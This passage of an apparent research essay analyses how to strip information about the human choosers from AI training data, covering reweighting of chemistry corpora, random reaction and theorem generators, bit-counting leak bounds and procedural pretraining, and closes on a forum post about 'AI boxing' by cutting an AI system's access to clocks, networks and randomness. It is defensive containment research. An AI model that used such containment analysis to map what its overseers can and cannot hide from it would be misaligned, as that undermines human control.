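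The chemistry literature is missing whole kinds of result in this way. Griffiths, Schwaller and Lee (2021), in *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences*, observe that it favours successful reactions and leaves out those where the ingredients did not react, so a model trained on it tends to predict that a reaction will occur. The model's uncertainty estimates may not reveal this gap. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard methods of estimating uncertainty can't identify predictions that are unreliable because training examples are missing.

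The list of 415 amines is therefore itself a selection, and giving each amine equal weight does not change which ones are on it. If chemists could have chosen from ten times as many, it would take about 1,900 bits to specify the 415 they used. Much of that information would reflect historical accident rather than what anybody wanted, but a perfectly even corpus would still contain all of it.

Weighting also leaves the variety within each type unchanged. After the amines are weighted equally, a popular one still has about 56 different crystals, each with a small weight, while a less common one has about three, each with a large weight. A reader who counts distinct crystals can recover the original popularity. Resampling with repeats doesn't help, because the repeats reveal which records were rare. Thinning works better. A developer could keep all 1,063 structures with the less common amines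 and a random 216 of the other 3,947, which would give both groups the same average number of structures per amine and leave 1,279 equally weighted records. But if even one amine has only a single structure, making all amines exactly equal without repeats would leave one structure per amine, or 415 in total.

Balancing a dataset by amine can leave its reaction conditions unbalanced. Jia and colleagues trained models to predict whether vanadium borate reactions would give good crystals, using either reactions that students had chosen or reactions with random conditions, with the same 37 amines in both sets. On 110 new reactions, the best model trained on the students' choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random conditions was right 79% of the time. (Only 41 of the 110 succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have scored 63%.) Jia and colleagues attribute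 the whole difference to the reaction conditions. That may be a little too strong, because the random set had ten reactions for each amine and the students' set may have been less even. But most of the students' reactions were at pH 8, and weighting them by amine would have done little to change that.

A developer could try to balance amines and conditions together, but 415 amines, eight pH levels and ten amounts of amine make 33,200 combinations. A corpus of 5,010 records would leave at least 85% of them empty. Survey researchers often use raking instead, which adjusts the totals for one feature at a time and repeats until all the totals match their targets. Raking would correct the share of each amine and each pH level but could miss a habit of using a particular amine at a certain pH.

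### Why no reference distribution is neutral

Even with a record of every possible item, somebody would have to decide what share of the corpus each should have. Suppose only ten molecules were possible, and eight of them shared scaffold A while the other two had scaffolds B and C. Scaffold A would make up 80% of the corpus if every molecule had an equal share, but 33% if every scaffold did. Neither weighting is more natural, since the choice depends on whether eight variants of a molecule count as eight things or one.

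Weighting molecules by description length makes their shares of the corpus depend on the choice of notation. A developer could write each molecule as a string of symbols and halve its share for every extra symbol, so that simple molecules are common and complicated ones rare. If the eight molecules with scaffold A take 12 symbols each and the other two take 10 each, scaffold A gets half the corpus. But if the notation has an abbreviation that shortens scaffold A's molecules to 9 symbols each, its share rises to 89%.

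Real notations contain such abbreviations. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (Ding, Hua and Huang, 2025) describes several systems for writing molecules as text, including SMILES, in which a molecule may have more than one string. SMILES lets chemists write carbon and a few other elements common in organic chemistry without brackets. Methane, one carbon atom with four hydrogens, is "C", while silane, the same arrangement around silicon, is "[SiH4]". If each additional character halved a string's share, methane would be 32 times as common as silane. davidad's organosilicon octopuses would presumably have abbreviated silicon instead.

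Changing the notation can change molecules' relative shares by a factor of about a million, even when the program that translates between the two notations is only 20 bits long. Defenders of description length can reply that no description's length changes by more than the length of that program. That limit makes the change hardly matter for very long descriptions, but most molecules have short ones.

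Giving all amines equal shares also requires choosing whether to equalise the number of attempts or the number of crystals. If some amines crystallise more readily than others, equalising the crystals would remove that chemical difference from the data along with the human preference.

The lack of a neutral reference distribution is less damaging than it sounds if the developer fixes the rule without looking at the corpus. Choosing one rule from a list of 1,000 can reveal at most ten bits about the person who chose it, no matter how many records the rule applies to, as with the rules in davidad's Go example. The damage comes from rules that contain long lists compiled by people. "Equal shares for all amines with up to ten carbon atoms" is a short rule, but "equal shares for these 415 amines" brings in the history of the field.

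### Whether weights change what a network learns

Even a well-balanced set of weights may have little effect on a large neural network. A small model can't fit every record, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A network large enough to get every training example right doesn't have to trade accuracy on some records for accuracy on others.

Byrd and Lipton tested reweighting by training networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights they tried. Networks trained with different weights agreed on individual pictures about as often as networks with different random starting points did (82% against 78%).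 The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which would raise agreement somewhat.

They found the same pattern in BERT, a language model, when they trained it to recognise paraphrases. There the effect took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally stop after three or four. Penalising large connection strengths, a common technique called L2 regularisation, restored part of the effect. However, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that how much it restores depends on settings unrelated to the weights, so a developer couldn't rely on calculating the right weights alone.

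Byrd and Lipton's most troublesome result for reweighting comes from unbalanced training sets. When they removed some of the pictures of one of two animals, the networks assigned more test pictures to the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. So the number of distinct examples still affected the predictions even though the weights no longer did. This gives a developer with plenty of records a reason to remove some of the common types instead of giving them less weight.

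Later work is consistent with this fading. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why it happens once a network can separate its training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study the effect of weighting before it fades. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without weights, the network had learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but it did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network learns to separate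 two common classes earlier than two rare ones by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, or roughly three when the imbalance is ten to one. Weighting removes this delay, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without weights.

All of these experiments used classifiers, and a system that generates molecules should behave differently. Its probabilities must add up to one, so it can't make one molecule more likely without making others less likely. The weights determine the best way to divide that probability, however long training continues. A system that predicts melting points from structures is more like the cat-and-dog networks, because it can in principle fit every record at once. If this is right, the effect of weights would last longest in generators, which are also likely to learn the most about how common each type of record is. Weights would also matter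 more for developers who pass through their data only once or twice. Neither Byrd and Lipton nor Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested these cases, so these predictions are inferences from how training works.

### Adding records where the corpus is thin

A developer can also collect more rare records instead of counting the existing ones many times. *ET-AL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method of doing this for materials databases, called entropy-targeted active learning. Crystals with more symmetry are usually more stable, but in two databases the less symmetrical ones look more stable. The researchers attribute this to uneven coverage. Human selection had created a false pattern that a model could learn as if it were a law of nature.

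The method divides materials among the seven crystal systems, which classify crystals by symmetry. For each system, it calculates the entropy of the materials' formation energies, which indicate stability. High entropy means the system's examples range widely from stable to unstable. It picks a system with low entropy, usually the lowest, and uses a statistical model to predict which candidate material would raise that entropy most. It then adds that material to the dataset with its true formation energy and repeats the process.

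To test the method, Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a bias. They took 1,000 materials from which they had removed, for example, every tetragonal crystal with a positive formation energy. The algorithm then added materials from a pool of 4,898 others over nearly 1,000 rounds, and the team made a comparison set by adding the same number at random. Both finished sets had 1,954 materials. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each set, 30 times per kind, to predict how strongly 5,000 further materials resist compression and shearing.

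The models trained on the targeted additions were consistently more accurate, and most of the materials with the largest improvements came from regions that the original 1,000 covered poorly. The paper shows the gain in charts, but its main text does not state its size. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves and the pool contained the materials they had removed, the test is weak evidence of how much the method would gain on a database with its natural biases.

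Adding records can fill gaps that weighting can't, but only with records from the candidate pool. Zhang and colleagues drew their pool from the same database as the rest of their data, so people had already selected it. A laboratory that could make any candidate would have a much wider pool. The method also requires people to choose a target. Zhang and colleagues chose equal diversity across seven crystal systems, though they acknowledge that the natural distribution may be uneven.

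Correcting an excess by adding records takes a very large number of them. Bringing the other 345 amines up to the average of the popular ones would take about 18,400 new crystals, nearly four times as many as chemists have published. Diluting the malaria list's 400 antimalarials to 0.004% would take 9.9 million new molecules without the core, whereas thinning them to that share would mean discarding 396 records.

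### Which standard reweighting can meet

In theory, reweighting can meet even the strict standard, under which the corpus carries no information about its choosers. Suppose that every possible chooser would give every item some chance of appearing, that the records are independent, and that the developer knows the actual chooser's probabilities, *p*, exactly. The developer fixes a target distribution, *q*, in advance, keeps each record with a probability proportional to *q*/*p*, and stops after keeping a set number of records. The kept records are a random sample from *q* whoever chose the originals, so the mutual information between the corpus and its chooser is zero.

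Real corpora meet none of these conditions. Chemists copy each other, so their records aren't independent. Some choosers would never make items that others make routinely. For example, choosers in a world without reactors would never make americium compounds. And the developer has to estimate *p* from the corpus, using features that people thought to measure. Even a small error in *p* leaves some evidence in each record, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of records.

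The budgeted standard allows the corpus to reveal a few bits in total. Reweighting can bring the evidence from one measured feature close to zero, but it doesn't limit the evidence from features nobody measured or items nobody made. A developer could therefore use it to reduce a leak but not to certify that the total is below ten bits. Reweighting can, however, support a narrow guarantee about listed pairs of choosers, as in distribution privacy, if the two choosers in each pair differ only in features that the developer has balanced.

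That leaves the practical standard, under which the trained system must form no usable model of people. Thinning the antimalarials to four makes it harder for a learner to infer an interest in malaria, and the developer doesn't have to find every other trace. Whether this is enough depends on the learner, so the trained system has to be tested. The paired-corpus test could be used for this if experimenters thinned both choosers' lists towards the same reference distribution and checked whether an inspector could still tell the resulting models apart.

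## Replacing human-chosen problems with random ones

Reweighting starts with records that people chose and tries to undo the effects of that choice. A developer can instead use a generator, a program that samples problems at random according to stated rules. Jia and colleagues end their paper on amines with a recipe for doing this in a laboratory. The chemist lists all the experimental options, defines distributions that leave out whatever is impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and samples from those distributions at random. Jia and colleagues claim that this removes human bias from the data.

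### Random reactions in a chemistry laboratory

The team tested this recipe with the vanadium borate models from the previous section. The random reactions made better training data than the students' choices, even though there were fewer of them (370 against 467). On 110 new reactions, with 11 amines that neither training set included, the best model trained on random conditions was right 79% of the time, against 69% for the best one trained on students' choices. The AUC scores, which measure how well a model ranks successes above failures (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), were 0.80 for random conditions and 0.64 for students' choices.

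The size of the advantage is uncertain. The two models gave different predictions for 23 of the test reactions. In every case, the model trained on students' reactions predicted failure and the model trained on random reactions predicted success, and 16 of the 23 reactions succeeded. If the two models were equally likely to be right about these reactions, the one trained on random reactions would still be right about 16 or more of them about 5% of the time. The team also ran the comparison with seven classifiers that differed in type or settings, and the students' reactions produced the more accurate model in three.

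The test reactions were also chosen at random, with ten sets of conditions for each amine. That suits a chemist who wants to explore, but it made the test more like the random training data than the students' data. A test on the reactions chemists usually run, nearly all of them at pH 8, might have favoured the model trained on students' reactions. The team then ran 100 reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed, with mixed results. For two amines, both models had made such predictions, and the model trained on students' reactions was right 16 times out of 20, against 12 out of 20 for the other. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions had made any, and 26 of those 60 reactions succeeded, with at least one success for every amine. The random data seems to have helped mainly by showing that unfamiliar conditions can work. Schrier and Norquist, two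 of the researchers, later wrote in *Rolling the dice again* that they do not claim random choice is the best way to build a dataset, only that it beats relying on people.

People still made many of the choices. The team decided to study vanadium borates, used fixed weights of boric acid, vanadium salt and water, heated every mixture to 90 °C for 24 hours, and picked 55 commercially available amines. Even the random choices followed precedent. The pH came from a triangular distribution that ran from 1 to 8.49 and peaked at 8, the value in the literature, while the amount of amine ran from 0.5 to 10 millimoles and peaked at 5. After rounding to whole numbers, 61% of reactions would have a pH of 6, 7 or 8, compared with 37.5% if all eight levels were equally likely. A reader with enough of these records could locate the peak and so recover the habit the chemists started from. Jia and colleagues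 had a good reason to include the peak, because they wanted to compare amines near the conditions people would have tried, but a developer who wants to remove the selection signal should use a distribution without one.

### A limit on what a generator can reveal

The peak at pH 8 leaks information about people, but once a reader has worked out the generator's rules, further random reactions reveal nothing more about them, whereas more of the students' choices would. The general argument that follows is a derivation that applies the data processing inequality to generators, and none of the papers on random experiments or theorem generation report it as a finding.

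Let *H* again stand for the facts about the choosers and *D* for the corpus. Let *G* be the whole generator, including its settings, lists and filters, and let *R* be the random numbers it uses. The generator computes *D* from *G* and *R* alone. If the random numbers have nothing to do with the choosers, then someone who already knows *G* learns nothing more about *H* from seeing *D*. It follows that

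*I*(*H*;*D*) ≤ *I*(*H*;*G*) ≤ the entropy of *G*.

The first inequality holds because *D* adds nothing about the choosers once *G* is known, so *G* and *D* together carry only *I*(*H*;*G*) bits about them. The second holds because *G* can't reveal more about the choosers than its own entropy, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which generator the developers would build. The number of records doesn't appear in the formula.

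In a laboratory, the corpus also depends on experimental results. With physics fixed, a given experiment's results don't depend on who chose it, so the limit still holds if the developer counts the equipment and scoring rules as part of *G*.

Suppose a developer writes a generator for reactions like those of Jia and colleagues, and puts every adjustable choice in a small settings file.

| Setting | Options | Bits |
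|---|---|---|
| Lowest, peak and highest pH | 8 for each | 9 |
| Lowest, peak and highest amount of amine | 16 for each | 12 |
| Temperature | 16 | 4 |
| Heating time | 8 | 3 |
| Largest number of carbon atoms in an amine | 16 | 4 |
| Total | | 32 |

The corpus reveals at most 32 bits about the people who filled in the file, however many reactions the developer runs. A human-chosen corpus that revealed 0.001 bits of new information with each record would pass that limit after 32,000 records. Because the file has a fixed length, the 32-bit limit also applies to maximal leakage, the worst-case measure.

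As with reference distributions, long lists can reveal much more than short rules. If the developer replaces the limit on carbon atoms with a list of 55 amines picked from 4,150 candidates, the list alone can carry about 420 bits, bringing the total to almost 450.

The 32 bits also leave out the program that reads the file, which somebody also had to write. A program of ten kilobytes contains 80,000 bits. Much of it would probably be the same whoever wrote it, but nobody can say exactly how much. The 32-bit figure is right only as a measure of what the settings reveal beyond what the program already reveals. A developer can reduce the amount left out by keeping the program short or by using a standard one written for some other purpose.

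A few bits can still identify the choosers, for example if only dye chemists would ever put the peak at pH 5. But unlike reweighting, a generator lets a developer bound the total leak without guessing what octopus chemists would have made. That makes it the most promising way to meet the budgeted standard. It would meet the strict standard only if every possible chooser were equally likely to build the same generator.

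Repeated tuning weakens the guarantee. A developer might train a system on the random reactions, dislike how it performs on tasks people care about, change the settings and start again. As long as only the 32-bit file changes, the final corpus still can't reveal more than 32 bits, though each round probably brings the actual leak closer to that limit. The limit rises when the developer changes anything outside the file. Trying 1,000 random seeds and keeping the one that gives the best system adds up to ten bits, because the random numbers now depend on what people want. Adding one of eight possible new rules adds up to three bits, so 200 such additions could add 600. In the extreme case, somebody decides whether to keep each record, which makes the corpus human-chosen again and can add a bit per record.

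### Forward deduction and saturation

Problem generators work better for mathematics than for chemistry because a program can check every proof without a laboratory. However, people care about only a tiny fraction of valid theorems.

In forward deduction, a program starts from axioms and derives what follows from them by rules of inference. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses a very small version with three axioms of propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "if" and "not". At each step, the program either puts one of the axioms on a stack or applies modus ponens, the rule that *X* and "if *X* then *Y*" together give *Y*. Whenever the stack contains a single formula, that formula is a theorem. For example, the program can prove "if *A* then *A*" by putting axiom 1 on the stack twice and axiom 2 once,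 then applying modus ponens twice.

At the start, the program chooses its actions at random, but Ota and colleagues chose the axioms and limited each attempt to seven actions. A seven-action proof needs four axioms and three uses of modus ponens, so at most 471 proofs are possible, including all the shorter ones. If the program can also start from 20 stored theorems, the maximum rises to about 1.4 million. Most of the eventual corpus therefore depends on which theorems the program stores.

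Saturation aims to derive every consequence of a set of axioms instead of choosing steps at random. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) took axioms from TPTP, a standard library of problems for theorem-proving programs. They ran the prover E on these axioms without giving it anything to prove, so it kept deriving consequences. An earlier generator by Eser Aygün and colleagues also started from TPTP axioms but made random choices. Quesnel and Sileo prefer saturation because random choices don't guarantee complex or varied results.

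The program makes random choices only after the deduction, when it turns theorems into questions, for instance in deciding how many irrelevant statements to mix in. People chose the five subjects (algebra, fields, geometry, set theory and topology), the axioms and the time limit. The number of consequences grows so fast that E always runs out of time, so the corpus also depends on which consequences E's designers made it try first. The axioms reflect much more human choice than Ota and colleagues' three. For example, one of the topology theorems concerns subspaces and bases, which are in the corpus only because somebody thought them worth defining.

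Quesnel and Sileo made 3,000 problems from their theorems and used them to test existing language models. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, averaged 93% on the easiest problems and 44% on the hardest. This is evidence that a generator can produce difficult problems. But Quesnel and Sileo did not train a system on their theorems, so the results don't show that a system would learn anything useful from them.

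### Enumerating proofs

Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, generates theorems without randomness. The method starts from the same three axioms as Ota and colleagues' program. It lists possible proofs from small to large, discards those in which modus ponens cannot apply, and records the most general theorem each remaining proof establishes. Wernhard had to decide how to measure a proof's size, how long a formula could be, and how many results to keep at each stage. In most runs the program kept the shortest formulas first.

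To see how much human mathematics enumeration would reach, Wernhard extracted 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from Metamath, a library of formal proofs. Plain enumeration found 554 of them. Two runs found 544 of these and generated about 52 million proofs in total, or about one new Metamath theorem per 96,000 proofs.

Wernhard then looked for useful lemmas by measuring how much each would shorten the other proofs. For instance, if a five-step argument appears in 11 places, storing it once saves 50 steps. In one list of lemmas ranked by this saving, 32 of the top 64 were theorems in the Metamath set. The ranking uses no information about what people like. This result is better evidence than the MathLib measurements that compressibility picks out some of the same theorems as people do, because the candidates came from a program instead of a human library. Short theorems of propositional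 logic are an easy case, though, and the agreement may not extend to topology. If it does, a developer could use compression to find worthwhile theorems without revealing much about who wanted them.

With these lemmas and a second technique for shortening proofs, the total rose to 734 theorems. The lemmas also helped other provers. Vampire, one of the strongest, went from solving 74% of the 1,374 problems to 94%.

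However, some information from Metamath had by then entered the generator. Wernhard made 100 test runs with lemmas and selected 13 that together proved many of the harder human theorems. That selection can carry up to 53 bits of information. The second technique used logical building blocks that Wernhard chose after analysing Metamath, and it's hard to say how many bits that added. Both steps were reasonable in a study that aimed to find human theorems, but a developer who wanted to hide human choices would have to avoid them.

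### Systems that pose their own problems

Some provers also learn which problems to attempt. *Minimo*, the system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a subject and learns to make conjectures and prove them.

After its random start, Ota and colleagues' program works in a similar way. It stores every theorem it has reached and repeatedly picks one at random as a goal. If it misses the goal but reaches another theorem, it treats those steps as a worked example of how to prove that theorem. After each round of training, it selects general theorems that it still has difficulty proving again and makes each one available as a single action. The researchers fixed how many it could add in each of six rounds at 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 38.

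The program discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which covered 30% of 30 logic textbook problems that the researchers used only for testing. Under the same rules, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved about 23% with one attempt per problem, and did better when given the 38 theorems. Some of the theorems that helped have no obvious use to a human reader. So a system can find useful mathematics without a library of human theorems, at least in a very small field.

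If a developer changed the seven-action limit after seeing the textbook score, the textbook would influence the corpus. A score out of 30 has 31 possible values, so it carries at most five bits, and ten rounds of tuning could add at most 50 bits about the textbook. That is a small amount of information, but the limit holds only if the developer sees just the total and not which problems the program solved.

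Self-play that starts from a language model can still carry information about people into the corpus. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes STP, in which a conjecturer invents new problems and a prover tries to solve them, so the system needs no external supply of data. But STP is built on a language model that has already learned from human text, and the model's billions of weights raise the entropy limit so high that it is useless as a guarantee. A developer who wants to keep information about people out of the corpus has to start the conjecturer from random weights and also check the problems it writes.

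The starting theorems matter even without a language model. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats conjecturing as a series of steps between neighbouring theorems. Two theorems can be neighbours only if each prover under consideration succeeds on both at nearly the same rate. The framework assumes that the system can efficiently list a theorem's neighbours. A system that explores this way will spend its time near its first theorems, so whoever chooses those theorems and the method of finding neighbours has a lasting influence on the corpus.

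### How interest filters bring back human taste

Generators produce far more problems than a developer can use, and most are dull. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* points out that rewarding a system for reaching anything new works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new results are interesting. Writing about the history of automated conjecture-making, Larson quotes Wang, who wrote an early program that produced logical statements and found the selection of interesting theorems "less easily mechanizable". Identifying what makes a theorem interesting is still a research goal in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti, 2024).

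An interest filter keeps only the generated problems judged worth having. Quesnel and Sileo used one called AGInTRater to choose among E's theorems. According to TPTP's *Automatic Rating of Interesting Theorems*, AGInTRater combines eight measures, including the number of symbols in a theorem, the size of its derivation and the proportion of interesting results that follow from it.

Another measure is surprisingness, which is high when a theorem combines symbols that rarely appear together in the axioms. According to TPTP's *Surprisingness*, the program takes each pair of symbols in the theorem, divides the number of axioms that contain both by the number that contain either, and subtracts the result from one. It then adds up the scores for all the pairs. If 20 axioms contain "subset" or "member" and 15 of them contain both, that pair scores 0.25. The page's example of a surprising theorem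 is that everybody's shoe size is a prime number. If no axiom contains both shoe sizes and primes, that pair scores 1.

This formula depends on how people wrote the axioms. Two sets of axioms can have the same consequences but group the symbols differently, and the same theorem will then get a different score under each set. Filtering theorems by surprise can therefore let people's notation habits affect which theorems the corpus contains.

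Human taste also enters through the choice of measures. Quesnel and Sileo describe theirs as "designed to emulate human judgment", although they don't claim that the scores agree with it. The qualities listed in TPTP's *Automatic Theorem Discovery* include being comprehensible, which means involving few concepts. That might suit any reasoner with limited memory, but the cut-off for "few" would probably be chosen to suit human memory. *Automated Generation of Interesting Theorems* treats the theorems that experts single out as interesting. It says its system can also find some that experts had not identified, but somebody still has to judge whether those are interesting.

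A filter like this may add few bits. If each of AGInTRater's eight measures could have one of 16 weights, the weights would carry at most 32 bits, as many as the settings file for the reactions. But these bits concern what people find interesting, which is much closer than a preference for pH 8 to the human judgement that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. A learner that sees only the surviving theorems might infer roughly what reviewers like. The filters in Ota and colleagues' and Wernhard's programs seem safer, since they select for generality, difficulty or compression, which non-human mathematicians might also value. A filter trained on human ratings would be the worst choice. If people marked 10,000 theorems as interesting or dull, the filter could carry up to 10,000 bits about human taste.

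### Enumerated molecules and random programs

A program can list every molecule that obeys a simple rule. For alkanes with up to 20 carbon atoms, there are about 618,000 ways to join the atoms. A developer who samples uniformly from this list has only one number to choose, the upper limit, but it largely determines the result, since about 59% of the sampled molecules will have exactly 20 carbon atoms. The developer also chose to use alkanes, and a rule that allowed more elements would require further decisions about which arrangements are stable.

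To find a listed molecule's melting point, however, somebody has to make the molecule or simulate it. Laboratories would tend to measure molecules that are easy to make from suppliers' stock, which would bring back some of the history that the list excluded. Simulation doesn't depend on suppliers' stock, but it adds the approximations that its programmers chose.

Random programs are easier, because running a program gives the correct answer with almost no effort. They are a form of procedural data, which is training data made by simple algorithms or random computation and contains no human records. The developer chooses the available instructions, the maximum length, the inputs and a time limit, which is necessary because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A language with only addition, subtraction and multiplication reveals much less about people than one with a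 built-in calendar. Many random programs do nothing interesting. Discarding those with constant output would help, and because this rule is a single yes-or-no setting, it would reveal at most one bit of information about people.

### A checklist for the decisions that remain

A developer can estimate an upper limit on how much a problem generator reveals about people by recording every decision people make while building it. A choice between *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and the limit is the sum over all the choices. For each choice, *n* has to include every option a different chooser could have taken, not just the ones the team discussed. The total will usually be too high, because many decisions reveal little about people, but an overestimate is safe for this purpose.

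| Decision to record | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and axioms | Vanadium borates; topology | Number of possible subjects or sets of axioms |
| Allowed items | 55 amines, or all amines up to a certain size | A few bits for a short rule, often hundreds for a list |
| Limits | Seven actions per proof; a time limit for E | Number of possible values |
| Probabilities and order | A peak at pH 8; shortest formulas first | Number of possible values or orderings |
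| Measurements | Whether crystals are larger than 0.01 millimetres | Number of possible quantities and thresholds |
| Interest filter | AGInTRater's eight measures | Possible measures and weights, plus any human ratings used in training |
| Software | The program that reads the settings file | Its full length, unless the developer takes it as given |
| Trained components | The language model in STP | No useful limit if it has learned from human data |
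| Discarded runs | Wernhard's selection of 13 runs from 100 | Up to 53 bits |
| Test scores consulted | Ota and colleagues' 30 textbook problems | Up to five bits each time somebody uses the score for tuning |
| Random seed | The best of 1,000 seeds | Up to ten bits, or none if a public random source supplies it after everything else is fixed |

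## What usefulness is lost, and how much signal to accept

A developer who has counted the decisions behind a generator can put an upper limit on how much its problems reveal about people. That limit matters only if a system trained on the problems can do something useful. Several teams have recently trained networks on procedural data to reduce their use of human data or computing time. They weren't trying to hide anything about people, so their results are evidence of how useful the data is, but not of how much it reveals about people.

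Procedural data keeps people's choices out only if it replaces human data. In most of these experiments, the network trains on procedural data first and then on human data as usual.

### Learning from random computation alone

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained networks on the output of other networks with random weights. A network can learn nothing from purely random characters, because no character helps to predict the next. Passing them through a computation can't add information, but it does add patterns that a network can learn.

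The program starts with a store of sequences, each 512 characters long. Half repeat a single character and half are noise. In each round, it creates a small recurrent network with fresh random weights. This kind of network reads a sequence one character at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The program runs some of the stored sequences through the network and replaces them with the output, so some sequences eventually pass through several random networks. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, then learns to predict the next character in samples from the store.

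After the transformer had trained on about 20 million sequences, Bloem tested it on passages it had not seen from Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the source code of Linux. It predicted the next character much better than chance, and better than a Markov model, which bases its predictions on counts of what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. Larger transformers did better. But the Markov model did better on most of the artificial tests, and the transformer failed to master a sequence in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse.

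Here procedural data did replace human data, but the transformer learned only a narrow skill. It could quickly find and use regularities in a passage. It had learned no facts about the subject of a Wikipedia article, and any information it had about English came from the few hundred characters it was given. A little human information also got in earlier, because Bloem tuned the training settings partly on real text. Comparing 100 combinations of settings would add at most seven bits.

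Bloem then trained one of these transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux code, alongside a copy that started from random weights. The pretrained one reached its best level about a million sequences sooner, but with plenty of human data available, the two ended up at similar levels. The comparison leaves out the 20 million random sequences used for pretraining, which Bloem justifies because many later tasks could share that computation. The pretrained one also kept most of its ability to predict other kinds of data while it trained on one of them. Bloem takes this as a sign of better generalisation, but leaves open how large the benefit would be in practice.

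### Procedural data before human data

The head start can be large. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models on simple list operations, such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates, before training them on human data. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to predict such text equally well, so each procedural token saved about 140 tokens of web text. Models needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The benefit also appeared in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

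We can't assume that rate of exchange would hold until no human text was left, because Jiang and colleagues found that more procedural data did not always help, and their model still needed about 360 million tokens from the web. A 45% cut in human data also does little to hide the people behind it. If 1,000 independent records carry 10 nats of evidence about their choosers, 550 carry 5.5 nats, which lowers the odds from 22,000 to 1 to about 245 to 1. But for a million records, the same cut lowers the total from 10,000 nats to 5,500, and either amount is conclusive.

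*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedural task involving a stack, a pile of symbols from which only the top one can be removed. The model reads instructions to add or remove symbols and then must list what remains. This task took up about 1% of the training tokens, and web text followed. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions that require several linked facts. On one set of these questions, the score of a 135-million-parameter model rose by up to 3.9 points out of 100, although its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed.

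The benefit disappeared when Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest symbol leaves first, or moved the stack task to after the web text. When the stack task came first, the benefit lasted through billions of tokens of text, but it was mainly confined to questions in which each step depends on the previous one. They tested only models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, which are tiny by 2026 standards.

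A developer comparing a cleaned corpus with the original should therefore test particular abilities, not just how well each system predicts held-out records. The result on timing also suggests that a developer who needs some human-chosen data should put the procedural data first.

### What this does for molecules

Chemistry is a harder test, because a random algorithm can't supply a real melting point. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a network in three stages. It first learned a procedural task, such as filling in the missing symbols of a reversed sequence. It then learned to fill in missing parts of 250,000 molecules from a public database. Finally, it trained on a smaller set of molecules with measured properties.

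The reversal task, a short exercise with no chemistry in it, helped most. It reduced the error in predicting lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, by 4.8%. A public version of the same network, trained on about 100 million molecules, or 400 times as many, did only slightly better, with an error 5.35% below the baseline.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the reversal task. Friedemann and colleagues chose the difficulty and length of each procedural task by how well it worked on lipophilicity. They also ran each of the first two stages only once per task, so they could not measure how much the result varies between runs of those stages. The reversal task reduced the error by 1.9% on 1,000 molecules from another dataset. On a third dataset, with 642 molecules, they found no clear benefit, and four of the five procedural tasks increased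 the average error.

Procedural tasks came closer to replacing human data in separate runs that skipped the 250,000 molecules. In those runs, the best setting of a bracket-matching task reduced the lipophilicity error by 10.6% compared with a network trained only on the measured molecules, starting from random weights. This baseline is weaker than the one used for the 4.8% figure. With much longer training on the procedural task, the benefit shrank and often became a loss.

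Skipping that stage removes more than 98% of the human-chosen molecules, but about 4,000 measured ones remain. If they were independent and leaked at the malaria list's rate of 0.0145 nats each, they would still provide 58 nats (about 84 bits), or odds of about 10²⁵ to 1. Procedural training can therefore greatly reduce the amount of human-chosen chemistry a system needs and still leave the selection signal far above a budget of ten bits.

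### The processor-design objection

Engineering needs facts that no generator can supply. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines davidad's test with removing an AI system's access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness. A commenter asked how such a system could design a faster processor. The commenter said it would need detailed knowledge of how current chip factories work, what other tools are available and how compilers translate programs. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working processor, and preferably a conversation about which compromises are acceptable. People might expect a more capable system to plan the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought that at best a few very narrow parts of this work would look the same in a universe with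 different physics, so the post could not claim that its approach preserved performance.

Some of that objection applies only to davidad's full test, in which the octopuses' atoms behave differently from ours. With physics held fixed, a system could learn how electrons move through silicon, but not which factories exist, what suppliers sell or which programs people want to run faster, because these are facts about people and their history.

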